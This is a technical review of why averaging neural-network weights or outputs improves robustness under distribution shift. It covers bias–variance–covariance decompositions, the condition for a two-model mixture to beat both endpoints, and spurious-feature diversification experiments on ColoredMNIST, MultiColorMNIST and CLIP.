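Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50, a standard image network, 20 times on each of three splits of the data. They compared DiWA with the single model that did best on held-out data from the training domains, and with an average of the checkpoints along one run. In these results, the classifier started from values fitted in advance:

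| Dataset (accuracy, %) | Single model | Average along one run | Average of 20 runs | Average of 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.9 | 87.8 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
| VLCS | 78.1 | 78.5 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| OfficeHome | 69.4 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| TerraIncognita | 50.4 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 51.9 |
| DomainNet | 44.3 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 65.6 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 68.0 |

Averaging weights within a single run gave three-quarters of the gain from averaging 20 runs. Only the other 0.5 points are evidence for the benefit of diversity, and they come from three of the five datasets. With a randomly initialized classifier, the margin over single-run averaging shrank to 0.2 points, and on TerraIncognita the 20-run average was a point worse.

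The formula only roughly fits the effect of adding runs. An average of five runs scored 67.1%. If accuracy behaved like squared error, averages of 5, 20 and 60 runs would achieve 80%, 95% and 98% of the possible gain, and going from 20 to 60 would add less than 0.1 points, but it added 0.4. The 60 models came from three different splits of the data, which probably lowered their covariance. Ramé and colleagues also attribute the improvement to the extra variety in the data.

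They tested the role of diversity more directly on OfficeHome's artistic images, measuring the diversity of each pair of models as the ratio of unshared to shared errors. The higher this ratio, the more the weight average improved on the mean accuracy of its members. With nine models, the accuracy gain rose by 0.297 per unit of diversity, and the slope was steeper for larger groups, consistent with the factor (M − 1)/M. Models from separate runs were more diverse than checkpoints from one run, and the accuracy advantage of averaging them grew as the number of models increased from 1 to 60.

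Mixing training objectives also seemed to help. Averages of 20 runs with the same objective scored between 67.3% and 67.8%, while an average of runs with three different objectives scored 68.4%. The standard deviations were 0.2 to 0.6 points, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

These results agree with the decomposition, and Ramé and colleagues argue that it fits them better than an explanation based on flat loss regions does. But diversity in errors is only a proxy for low covariance. The experiments do not estimate bias, variance and covariance directly, so they don't show how much of the 2-point gain comes from each term.

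### The failure on ColoredMNIST

ColoredMNIST tests the other prediction, that averaging fails under correlation shift. The task is to classify handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). A random 25% of the labels are flipped, as *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) describes, so a classifier that relies on the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Each image is also red or green, and colour can predict the label better than shape does. In the hardest of DomainBed's three tests, colour matches the label 80% or 90% of the time in the training domains and 10% of the time in the test domain.

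Single models scored 10.3% on the reversed domain, averages along one run 10.0%, output averages 9.9% and weight averages of 20 runs 10.6%. These are the scores of classifiers that go by colour. When every run makes the same mistake on 90% of the inputs, bias² is 0.90, the variance is zero and the number of runs makes no difference. (The flipped labels break the no-noise assumption, but that adds error which no model could avoid and does not affect the argument.)

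The network could reach higher accuracy on this task. When Ramé and colleagues chose each method's model by accuracy on the test domain, IRM and Fishr, which are designed to find relations that hold across the training domains, reached 58.5% and 58.9%. Single models reached 21.5%, while the weight average of 20 runs stayed at 10.6%. A few runs or checkpoints evidently relied on colour a little less, and uniform averaging removed that advantage.

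The ColoredMNIST result may not apply to every spurious feature. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) argues that averaging lowers the risk of failure when the models rely on different spurious features. ColoredMNIST has only one, and all the runs learn it. When several features fit the reference data equally well, that data may contain no inputs for which they lead to different predictions. The runs can then differ on such inputs, and their errors count partly as variance. The experiment shows only that averaging does not remove an error that all the runs share.

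### Tests from 2026

Later work has used the decomposition more often than tested it. The closest thing to a replication with similar runs is from Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*. They fine-tuned Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text, four times with the same recipe and different random seeds. On 743 test questions, weight averages of two, three and four models beat the mean of their members by 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3 points. The 95% interval for the four-model gain was −0.6 to 1.3 points. On two shifted sets, the four-model average scored 1.3 points above one of its members on the first and 0.6 points below it on the second. However, the base model was near chance on the first set, and the second had only 156 items.

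The formula predicts a small gain when runs hardly differ, and two of these models disagreed on only 9.5% of decisions. In a second family of runs, trained with some option names rewritten, averages of two runs gained 1.1 points (interval 0.6 to 1.7). The test is too small to check whether the gain grows with M, as the formula predicts.

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, estimated the bias, variance and covariance terms for language models. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models of three sizes separately on mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual text and safety, and saved each model at several points, from a quarter of its best training length to five times that length. Longer training lowered the bias but raised the variance and covariance. Equal-weight averages of the five models scored highest with short training and 14 to 23 points lower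 with the longest.

With five models, the covariance has a weight of 4/5 and the variance 1/5, so a rise in covariance could substantially increase the averaged model's error. But models trained on five different tasks are not identically distributed, and the loss barrier between them also grew with training, which suggests the locality term as an alternative cause. Kozodoi and colleagues call their account an "explanatory hypothesis".

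The cross-entropy measurements in *A Broader Look at Model Merging* come from 20 training sets for each data size, a suitable design for estimating variance. But they also concern models for different tasks, such as classifying satellite images and reading digits, and they do not separate covariance from variance. In *Leveraging Model Soups to Classify Intangible Cultural Heritage Images*, Tran, Nguyen and Pham (2026) averaged checkpoints of one run and attributed the resulting accuracy gain, from 71.43% to 72.36%, to lower variance. They did not measure the variance, and the gain amounts to seven more correct answers on 749 test images.

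## The condition for an average of two unequal models to beat both

A zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version have different expected outputs, so averaging them can change the bias, which averaging similar runs never does. Suppose that on some image the zero-shot model's output is 0.3 too high and the fine-tuned model's is 0.2 too low every time the fine-tuning is repeated. Their equal average is then 0.05 too high.

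The simplest way to treat such a pair is to take both models as fixed and work out the error of their average directly.

### Two errors and their product

Let r<sub>0</sub> = f(x, θ<sub>0</sub>) − y be the zero-shot model's error on one input, and r<sub>1</sub> the fine-tuned model's. Because the shares sum to one, the error of the output average is (1 − α)r<sub>0</sub> + αr<sub>1</sub>. Squaring it and taking the mean over the test inputs gives

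e(α) = (1 − α)² e<sub>0</sub> + 2α(1 − α) c + α² e<sub>1</sub>.

Here e<sub>0</sub> and e<sub>1</sub> are the two models' mean squared errors, and c is the mean of r<sub>0</sub>r<sub>1</sub>, the error product. It is large when the models err in the same direction on the same inputs, and negative when they tend to err in opposite directions. (With several classes, r<sub>0</sub> and r<sub>1</sub> are vectors and the product is an inner product.)

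This curve is a parabola that never bends downward. Its slope at α = 0 is 2(c − e<sub>0</sub>), so a small share of the fine-tuned model helps exactly when c < e<sub>0</sub>. At α = 1 the slope is 2(e<sub>1</sub> − c), so a small share of the zero-shot model helps exactly when c < e<sub>1</sub>. Some average beats both models if and only if both conditions hold:

c < min(e<sub>0</sub>, e<sub>1</sub>).

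The lowest point is then at

best α = (e<sub>0</sub> − c) / (e<sub>0</sub> + e<sub>1</sub> − 2c).

Take e<sub>0</sub> = 0.25, e<sub>1</sub> = 0.30 and c = 0.15. The best α is 0.10/0.25 = 0.4, and the error there is 0.09 + 0.072 + 0.048 = 0.21, below both endpoints. Raising c while keeping the two errors fixed shrinks the gain and then removes it:

| Error product c | Best α | Error at best α | Error at α = 0.5 |
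|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.233 | 0.238 |
| 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.249 | 0.258 |
| 0.26 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.268 |

At c = 0.26, every mixture is worse than the zero-shot model, although the equal mixture is better than the mean of the two errors, 0.275. At c = 0.24, a mixture with a small share of the fine-tuned model barely beats both models, but the equal mixture doesn't. The test on unfamiliar bird species had the same pattern, with a gain at α = 0.25 and none at α = 0.5.

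If the two models are equally accurate, c equals their common error when they make identical errors and is smaller otherwise, so averaging helps whenever their errors differ at all. If one model is more accurate, their errors have to differ more. Dividing c by √(e<sub>0</sub>e<sub>1</sub>) gives a correlation between the errors, which must be below the square root of the ratio of the smaller error to the larger. This limit is 0.91 in the example and would be 0.5 if one model had four times the other's error.

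Mixing also reduces the variance between fine-tuning runs. The zero-shot weights are the same in every run, so this variance enters the formula only through e<sub>1</sub>, which is multiplied by α². An equal mixture of the fine-tuned and zero-shot models keeps a quarter of the variance, whereas an average of two independently fine-tuned models keeps half.

### From economic forecasts to CLIP

The formula for the best α is much older than weight averaging. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces it to Bates and Granger, who in 1969 looked for the best weights for combining two forecasts. They assumed unbiased forecasts and minimized the variance of the combined error. The same algebra also covers biased models if mean squared errors replace the variances.

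*Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (Zhu, Cui and Zhang, 2024) applies this reasoning to zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP. Its main derivation assumes that the two models' errors are independent and average to zero, which makes c zero and the best α equal to e<sub>0</sub>/(e<sub>0</sub> + e<sub>1</sub>). This assumption is too optimistic, because it implies that some average always beats both models. Two models that share most of their training are likely to err on many of the same images. In the example above, where c is 0.15, assuming independence would give a predicted error of 0.136 instead of 0.21.

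Their method does not depend on that prediction. It gives each image its own α, since one model may be much the better on sketches and the other on species of newt. They first collected the training images that the zero-shot model got wrong and the fine-tuned model got right. The closer a test image's features lie to that set, the larger the share the fine-tuned model receives. For a mid-sized CLIP (ViT-B/16), the results were:

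| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 53.7 |
| Weight average | 82.5 | 60.6 |
| Output average | 82.2 | 60.2 |
| Output average, α set per image | 82.3 | 61.8 |

The weight average and the output average differ by less than half a point, so a formula for output averages is a reasonable guide here. Setting α for each image added 1.6 points on the distribution shifts. Some of that gain may come from how Zhu and colleagues chose the fixed α used for comparison, which they did by accuracy on reference data.

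The choice of α also explains a case in which averaging seems to fail. On STL-10, another set of everyday objects, the zero-shot model scored 98.4%, the model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored 96.1%, the output average 96.6% and the weight average 97.8%. The α that suited CIFAR-10 gave accuracy about 2 points lower on STL-10 than the best α there, enough to account for the output average's whole shortfall against the zero-shot model.

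### Disagreement against the gap in error

A rearrangement of the formula makes the condition easier to interpret. Let D be the mean squared difference between the two models' outputs, which equals e<sub>0</sub> + e<sub>1</sub> − 2c. Then

e(α) = (1 − α)e<sub>0</sub> + αe<sub>1</sub> − α(1 − α)D.

The first two terms are the weighted mean of the models' errors. The last term is the spread of the models' outputs around the ensemble's output, which Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) called the ambiguity in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. They proved the identity for any number of networks whose shares are positive and sum to one. In the example, D is 0.25. At α = 0.4, the weighted mean is 0.27 and the ambiguity is 0.06, so the difference is again 0.21.

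In these terms, c < min(e<sub>0</sub>, e<sub>1</sub>) becomes

D > |e<sub>0</sub> − e<sub>1</sub>|.

An average of two unequal models can beat both only if they disagree by more than the gap between their errors. With c = 0.15, the disagreement is 0.25, well above the gap of 0.05. With c = 0.26, the disagreement is only 0.03, so the average no longer beats both models.

As Krogh and Vedelsby emphasized, we can measure disagreement without labels, but we need labels to measure the gap in error. If we have only unlabeled images of a new kind, we can measure how much the zero-shot and fine-tuned models disagree, but we can't tell whether they disagree enough for the average to beat both.

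They also described the best shares for larger ensembles. At those shares, error minus ambiguity is the same for every network that has a nonzero share. In the two-model example, 0.25 − 0.04 and 0.30 − 0.09 both equal 0.21. A network's best share can be zero if it is too inaccurate or too similar to the others. For two models, that happens when c reaches the smaller of the two errors.

### Why convexity gives only the weaker claim

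Ambiguity is never negative, so the average is never worse than the weighted mean of its members' squared errors. Every convex loss ℓ has this property, by Jensen's inequality:

ℓ((1 − α)f<sub>0</sub> + αf<sub>1</sub>, y) ≤ (1 − α)ℓ(f<sub>0</sub>, y) + αℓ(f<sub>1</sub>, y).

The right side is the straight line between the endpoints' losses, so the inequality is the weaker claim, stated for loss instead of accuracy. Convexity alone can't prove the stronger claim, because the inequality also holds for pairs of models where no average beats the better one. If the correct output is 0 and two models output 1 and 2, their squared errors are 1 and 4. Their equal-weight average has a squared error of 2.25, which is below the mean of 2.5 but more than twice the better model's error. Both models err in the same direction, and c is 2.

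*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extended the ambiguity decomposition to cross-entropy and several other losses. The cross-entropy version requires averaging the members' scores before turning them into probabilities. The combined model's loss is then the members' mean loss minus a measure of their disagreement. This still guarantees a gain only over the members' mean loss. In the earlier two-class example, the combined model's loss was 0.29, which was lower than the mean of 0.40 but higher than the better model's 0.11. Wood and colleagues complain that people often wrongly cite the squared-error identity as the reason all ensembles work.

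When two models' probabilities are averaged, there is an exact condition for the mixture to have lower cross-entropy than both. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) states it for mixtures of two forecasts and applies it to the Bank of England's inflation forecasts. Let ρ be the probability the fine-tuned model assigns to the correct label divided by the probability the zero-shot model assigns to it. Some mixture beats both models if and only if the mean of ρ and the mean of 1/ρ are both above 1.

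Suppose the zero-shot model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct labels of two images, and the fine-tuned model assigns 0.4 and 0.8. The mean of ρ is then 1.56 and the mean of 1/ρ is 1.31. The zero-shot model has an average loss of 0.65, the fine-tuned model 0.57, and their equal mixture 0.51. As with squared error, the mixture can beat both models only if each is clearly better than the other on some inputs.

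### Squared error and accuracy can part ways

As with similar runs, a lower squared error need not mean higher accuracy. Suppose two models estimate the probability that an image shows a cat rather than a dog, and both are given the same two images of cats. The zero-shot model gives 0.6 for the first image and 0.1 for the second, while the fine-tuned model gives 0.1 and 0.6. Their equal average is 0.35 for each image, so it classifies both as dogs.

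Each model is right once whether both are dogs or both are cats. The average makes the same predictions in either case, but its accuracy is 100% if both are dogs and 0% if both are cats, even though D is 0.25 and averaging lowers the squared error by 0.0625 both times.

Wood and colleagues proved that when the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the difference between the members' average error and the ensemble's error depends on the labels, whatever the rule for combining the members. This difference therefore can't be determined from a measure of disagreement alone.

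The condition on c isn't necessary for a gain in accuracy either. If the zero-shot model assigns probabilities of 0.49 and 0.9 to the correct classes of two images, and the fine-tuned model assigns them 0.6 and 0.3, then e<sub>0</sub> is 0.135 and c is 0.137, so no average has a lower squared error than the zero-shot model. But the equal average assigns the correct classes 0.545 and 0.6 and gets both images right, while each model alone gets one wrong.

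The two measures are more closely connected when both models' probabilities are already close to the true ones. Zhu and colleagues rely on a 1996 result by Tumer and Ghosh that, in this case, the avoidable part of the classification error is proportional to the variance of the errors in the estimated probabilities. A model fine-tuned on photographs is more likely to estimate probabilities this accurately on ordinary photographs than on sketches. On shifted data, the condition on c therefore explains how a mixture can beat both models, but the accuracy gain also depends on which model's prediction the mixture follows when they disagree.

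### Do the two models really err differently?

Wortsman and colleagues looked for the difference in the simplest case, where fine-tuning changes only the final layer. They used two main measures:

- Prediction diversity is the share of test images on which the two classifiers disagree and one of them is right.
- Representation dissimilarity is one minus CKA (centered kernel alignment), which compares two models by whether they treat the same pairs of images as similar.

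Any two classifiers differ somewhat, so measuring the diversity of the zero-shot and fine-tuned classifiers requires a baseline. Two linear classifiers fine-tuned on the same data end up almost identical, so "Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" uses a pair fine-tuned on different random halves of ImageNet. It finds that the zero-shot and fine-tuned classifiers are diverse relative to that pair on both ImageNet and the shifted datasets, even though they share an image encoder.

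Neither measure is the error product, and part of prediction diversity reflects the models' unequal accuracy. If the zero-shot model scores 73%, the fine-tuned model scores 69% and exactly one of them is right on 12% of the images, then the zero-shot model alone is right on 8% and the fine-tuned model alone on 4%. Only the 4% can help the mixture beat the zero-shot model. With the final layer fine-tuned, the part of diversity due to unequal accuracy is 8.6 points on ImageNet, where the accuracies were 76.6% and 85.2%, and between 1.6 and 5.3 points on the five shifts.

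Diversity is also a poor guide to the size of the gain. *LE-GDA* (2026), which builds ensembles of CLIP-based classifiers, compared how often two classifiers erred on the same example with the rate expected if their errors were independent. Ensembles with less overlap did not reliably gain more (rank correlation 0.22, p = 0.17). Some theory on zero-shot and fine-tuned models assumes diverse predictions instead of measuring diversity, as *Generalized Logit Adjustment* (2023) does.

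The accuracy of the averages is better evidence. If the zero-shot and fine-tuned classifiers had failed on the same images, their equal mixture could not have beaten both on all five shifted sets. Averaging with a much weaker model can help too. Wortsman and colleagues averaged zero-shot CLIP's outputs with those of EfficientNet-B6, another separately trained network, which scored only 62.3% on the five shifts. The equal average scored 75.9%, above CLIP alone.

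### A 2026 bound for models trained with unequal settings

The two-model formula doesn't account for how training produced e<sub>0</sub>, e<sub>1</sub> and c. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, start from the training settings instead. They consider several models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, each on its own task with its own batch size and number of training steps, and prove an upper bound on the merged model's excess error. This is its loss on new data from those tasks minus the lowest loss any weights could reach on the training data.

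One part of the bound concerns stability, meaning how far the merged weights would move if a single training example were different. The expected squared movement is at most

16η² Σ λ<sub>i</sub>K<sub>i</sub>(σ<sub>i</sub>² + 3b<sub>i</sub>ζ<sub>i</sub>²)/n<sub>i</sub>,

where η is the learning rate and λ<sub>i</sub> is model i's share. K<sub>i</sub> is its number of training steps, b<sub>i</sub> its batch size and n<sub>i</sub> its number of training examples. The noise in its gradients is σ<sub>i</sub>², and ζ<sub>i</sub>² measures how much its task differs from the others. Longer training and higher learning rates make the merged model less stable, while more data makes it more stable. The other part of the bound depends on how well the merged weights fit the training data, and some of its terms shrink with more training. Hence the trade-off that Li and colleagues emphasize, in which training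 each model for too long can harm the merged one.

In their experiments on up to 20 image classification tasks, the effects were mostly in the predicted directions. More data per task helped, while higher learning rates and merging more tasks hurt. The effect of longer training varied between networks, which is consistent with the bound. However, the proof does not reconcile two of its assumptions, since the stability part uses a learning rate proportional to 1/K and the other part uses one proportional to 1/√K.

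The theory does not cover averaging a fine-tuned model with the pretrained (zero-shot) model, which has taken no fine-tuning steps. This causes no problem in the stability part, where K<sub>i</sub> = 0 removes that model's term. But the other part contains the sum of λ<sub>i</sub>²/K<sub>i</sub>, which is infinite if any model with a positive share has taken no steps. The zero-shot model can't be left out of the sum either, because the theorem requires the fine-tuned models' shares to add up to one.

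Even an extended version would not explain why a mixture beats both endpoints under distribution shift. The bound applies to new data from the fine-tuning tasks, not shifted data, and it limits the merged model's error without comparing it with the endpoints' errors. If the endpoints' errors are 0.25 and 0.30, a guarantee that the mixture's error is below 0.40 allows an error of 0.21, which beats both endpoints, but also 0.27, which beats only one.

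## How different spurious features cancel in an average

An average of two unequal models can beat both only if their errors differ enough. One proposed reason that a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version make different errors on shifted data is that they rely on different shortcuts, which skew their predictions in different directions.

### A brown dog on grass

Suppose a classifier has to tell dogs, cows and camels apart. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, because it predicts the label on both reference and shifted data. In the training photographs, background and fur also predict the label. Dogs are black and stand on floors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. Background and fur are spurious features, because they predict the label reliably only on reference data.

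The example comes from *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, in which Lin, Tan and colleagues try to explain why WiSE-FT works. They imagine two models that both use shape. One also uses the background, and the other also uses the fur. Both classify the training photographs correctly. For a brown dog on grass, they give these scores:

| Features used | Dog | Cow | Camel |
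|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The average is right even though both models are wrong, because averaging halves each misleading score while the score for shape, on which the models agree, stays at 0.4. In the squared-error formula, each model has an error of 0.72 and the error product c is 0.36, so the average has an error of 0.54.

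Averaging splits the misleading evidence between two wrong classes rather than removing it, and neither share is large enough to outscore the correct class. If the brown dog stood on sand, both models would score it (0.4, 0, 0.6), and so would their average. Cancellation therefore requires spurious features that differ and also favor different wrong classes.

Much research on distribution shift is aimed at training models to ignore spurious features. Lin and colleagues argue that a model can also do better by using more of them, since each one then has less influence on the result.

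### Right answers that neither model gives

The dog example suggests looking in real mixtures for images that both endpoints get wrong and the mixture gets right. Lin and colleagues call these cases FalseFalseTrue. They mixed the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights of a mid-sized CLIP model (ViT-B/16) and sorted each test set's images into eight groups by whether the zero-shot model, the fine-tuned model and the mixture were each right.

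The reverse also happens. On about 0.5% of the images in every test set, both endpoints are right and the weight-averaged model is wrong. Averaging scores cannot cause this, because a class that has the highest score in both models also has the highest average score. On these images, then, the weight average differs from the output average. Lin and colleagues treat such differences as random and subtract this 0.5% from the FalseFalseTrue share.

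FalseFalseTrue images are much more common than the reverse case, especially on the shifted sets. Their share can be compared with the mixture's net gain over the better endpoint:

| Shifted test set (%) | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Mixture | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 70.9 | 72.8 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 65.6 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.8 | 36.7 | 52.2 | 2.4 |
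| ImageNet Sketch | 48.2 | 46.3 | 53.9 | 5.7 |
| ObjectNet | 53.0 | 49.6 | 57.3 | 4.3 |

Even after the subtraction, the FalseFalseTrue share exceeds the net gain on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, so it is above 1.1% of the images on ImageNet-R and above 2.4% on ImageNet-A. The mixture must therefore score below the zero-shot model on the images that exactly one endpoint gets right. If the share on ImageNet-R were 2%, the mixture would score 0.9 points lower on those images. Lin and colleagues attribute this loss to the fine-tuned model's overconfidence, which lets its answer prevail even where it is wrong. Choosing between the endpoints' answers thus lowered the mixture's accuracy on these two sets, and the whole gain came from answers that neither endpoint gave.

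The subtraction is only a rough correction, because a random disturbance may not fix as many predictions as it breaks. Images that both models get wrong may be close decisions, so their predictions may change easily, but the new prediction can also be wrong.

FalseFalseTrue cases, where both models are wrong but their average is right, do not prove that spurious features are responsible either. For the true class to have the highest average score, it is enough that it comes a close second in both models, behind a different class in each. Different spurious features would produce that pattern, as would any other source of unrelated errors.

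### Counting points in a three-class model

In the paper's theory, classification works much like counting votes. An image has several invariant and several spurious features, and each model learns some of them. With unlimited reference data, the best classifier gives all the learned features equal weight. Each learned feature then adds one point, apart from a little noise, to the score of one class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

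An invariant feature always adds its point to the true class. A spurious feature does the same on reference data. On shifted data, its link to the label breaks with probability p, and its point then goes to one of the three classes at random. The point therefore goes to the true class with probability 1 − 2p/3 and to each wrong class with probability p/3. At p = 0.9, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3, so a spurious feature is only slightly better than a random guess.

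In Proposition 1, each of two models has two invariant and three spurious features, and they share none. For a single model, the true class starts with two points, and there are two ways to lose:

- All three spurious points go to the same wrong class, which wins 3 to 2. This has probability 2(p/3)³, or 5.4% at p = 0.9.
- Two points go to one wrong class and the third to the other, which gives a tie at 2. This has probability 6(p/3)³, or 16.2%, and the noise decides half of these ties wrongly.

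The accuracy of a single model is therefore 1 − 5p³/27, which is 86.5%. The paper's proposition mistakenly gives 1 − p³/9, or 91.9%. The proof in the paper's appendix gives 86.5%, and simulations with 20,000 training examples gave 86.6%.

In the average, the true class starts with four points. A wrong class now needs at least five of the six spurious points to win outright, and it can tie with five if the sixth goes to the true class, or with four if the other two go to the remaining wrong class. The accuracy is

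1 − 2p⁵/81 − 17p⁶/729,

or 97.3% at p = 0.9. Averaging cuts the error rate from 13.5% to 2.7%.

Averaging helps this much because the models are wrong only by small margins. Because of its invariant features, a model can favor a wrong answer by at most one point but the right answer by up to five. When one model is wrong and the other right, the right one usually has the larger margin and determines the average's prediction.

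FalseFalseTrue cases, where both models are wrong but their average is right, contribute only 0.6 points of the 10.8-point gain in this example. Both models are wrong on 1.8% of the images, and the average corrects about a third of those. The theory predicts such cases, as Lin and colleagues say, but they matter less here than on the ImageNet shifts. Adding classes would probably make them more common, since two models would have more ways to make different mistakes.

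Accuracy in this theory is an average over random shifts. Earlier theory mostly considers the worst possible shift, under which any model that uses spurious features can fail, including an average of such models. If all six spurious features point to the same wrong class, the averaged model chooses that class over the correct one, 6 to 4.

### Unequal models, and when the average loses

Proposition 2 covers models with any number of features. If a model has n<sub>v</sub> invariant and n<sub>s</sub> spurious features, its accuracy on shifted data is approximately

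F( [n<sub>v</sub> + (1 − p)n<sub>s</sub>] / √n<sub>s</sub> ),

where F is an increasing function that depends on p. The numerator is the true class's expected lead over either wrong class. An invariant feature adds 1 to that lead, and a spurious feature adds only 1 − p. The denominator measures how much the lead varies, and it grows with the square root of n<sub>s</sub> because the spurious features vary independently.

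For an equal average of two models without shared features, both kinds of feature simply add up. Two models with the same numbers of features double the numerator but raise the denominator only by a factor of √2, so the ratio rises by 41%. (Shared features change the formula, and Proposition 3 uses them to explain why averaging weights can beat averaging outputs.)

Lin and colleagues represent WiSE-FT with a zero-shot model that has two invariant and four spurious features, and a fine-tuned model that has lost one invariant feature and gained two spurious ones. The table below shows the results at p = 0.9. The last column comes from counting every combination of points exactly, because the formula is an approximation for large numbers of features.

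| Model | Invariant | Spurious | Ratio inside F | Exact accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 2 | 4 | 1.20 | 84.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 6 | 0.65 | 65.0 |
| Equal average | 3 | 10 | 1.26 | 87.7 |

The paper prints 0.97 for the fine-tuned model, but its formula gives 1.6/√6 = 0.65. The average beats the zero-shot model by 3.4 points, even though the fine-tuned model is almost 20 points worse than the zero-shot model. This resembles the satellite and wildlife results, where the much weaker zero-shot model improved the mixture.

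The average's advantage is small, however. If the fine-tuned model had nine spurious features instead of six, the average's ratio would be 4.3/√13 = 1.19, below the zero-shot model's 1.20. Lin and colleagues give another case, in which the stronger model has five invariant and 20 spurious features and a ratio of 1.57. Averaging it with a model that has 20 other spurious features and no invariant ones lowers the ratio to 1.42. If the weaker model has one invariant feature, the average's ratio is 1.58, slightly above the stronger model's.

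These losses depend on weighting the two models equally. If the fine-tuned model's points are weighted by α and the zero-shot model's by 1 − α, the pair in the table does best at α = 0.31, with a ratio of 1.37. With unequal weights, even the partner without invariant features helps, raising the ratio from 1.57 to 1.63 at α = 0.22. In this theory, some mixture always beats both models if they share no features and p is below 1, because their errors are then independent. This is the same optimistic assumption that guaranteed a gain in the derivation by Zhu and colleagues.

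### Thirty-two coloured patches

To test the idea on trained networks, Lin and colleagues built MultiColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digit images that each contain 32 coloured patches. In the training images, the colour of every patch reveals the digit. In the test images, each patch independently has probability p of taking one of ten colours at random instead. In a control set, SingleColorMNIST, all 32 patches in each image have the same colour, so there is only one spurious feature.

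They trained pairs of small networks from different random weights and averaged their outputs, repeating the experiment with 20 random seeds:

| p | 32 features: single networks (%) | 32 features: average (%) | One feature: single networks (%) | One feature: average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.8 and 96.1 | 98.1 | 54.9 and 55.0 | 54.9 |
| 0.7 | 71.1 and 71.8 | 78.6 | 37.4 and 37.6 | 37.4 |
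| 0.8 | 48.6 and 49.3 | 55.3 | 27.9 and 28.1 | 27.9 |
| 0.9 | 26.0 and 26.6 | 29.3 | 19.3 and 19.5 | 19.3 |

With 32 spurious features, averaging two networks adds 2 to 7 points of accuracy. Averaging 16 networks at p = 0.8 raises accuracy from 49.3% to 64.9%. With one spurious feature, averaging two or 16 networks does not improve on a single network, which matches DiWA's failure on ColoredMNIST.

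Lin and colleagues also blacked out one patch at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. Each network depended on its own subset of patches, and the average depended on more of them. This is direct evidence for the mechanism because the experimenters know which features are spurious and can remove them one by one.

The experiment provides less evidence about the role of invariant features. In the control, a classifier that used only the colour would score 1 − 0.9p, or 28% at p = 0.8. The networks scored almost exactly that at every p, so they evidently made little use of the digit's shape. The networks trained on 32 patches may also have ignored shape. A classifier that counted all 32 patches equally and ignored the digit would score about 90% at p = 0.8, far more than the 16 networks achieved. The gain could therefore come entirely from pooling many weak cues that still point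 to the correct digit more often than to any particular wrong one.

Pooling the patches helps only because a patch is random when its link to the label breaks. If every patch were as misleading as the colour in the hardest ColoredMNIST test, a classifier that used more patches would do worse.

### How well the premises fit CLIP

The theory assumes that features are orthogonal, so that one never adds to the score of another, and that their links to the label break independently. Real shifts often break several links at once, as when a sketch removes colour, texture and background together. If the six spurious features in Proposition 1 always pointed to the same class, each model and the average would be right 40% of the time at p = 0.9.

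Two models may also learn the same spurious feature because it is the easiest to learn. In *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a language model fine-tuned to separate Spanish code from English prose then sorted Spanish prose and English code by language. If language is the stronger feature, retraining would probably lead to the same shortcut. A zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version are more likely to rely on different shortcuts because they learned from different data, but they also share most of their training.

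Judging by the simulations, assuming unlimited training data does little harm to the predictions for shifted data, but it makes every model almost perfect on reference data. The theory therefore can't explain why the mixture also gains on ImageNet itself, from 81.3% to 81.7% for the model tested here. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model has higher reference accuracy because it has seven features instead of six. But in their own proof, a single model's reference accuracy does not depend on the number of features.

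For CLIP itself, the evidence about features comes from Grad-CAM heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. The heat maps highlight different regions for the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, and more of the image for the mixture. This fits the account, but a single region can contain several features. A patch of fur can supply colour, texture and part of the animal's outline, and a heat map does not show which of these mattered or whether it was spurious. Lin and colleagues write, about a related test, that it is hard to identify how much a model relies on either kind of feature in real datasets.

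The controlled experiments have a different weakness. They average the outputs of networks that started from different random weights, whereas WiSE-FT averages the weights of two networks with a common history. Lin and colleagues left weight averaging on MultiColorMNIST to future work because they had no suitable pretrained model. They also cite 2020 results by Allen-Zhu and Li to show that networks learn different features from the same data, but those networks also started from different random weights, so their features may differ more than those of a model and its fine-tuned version.

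### With two classes, two wrong answers stay wrong

The dog example needs at least three classes. With only two, if both models score the wrong class higher, every average of their scores does too. An output average therefore can't produce a FalseFalseTrue case, and a weight average can produce one only where it differs from the output average.

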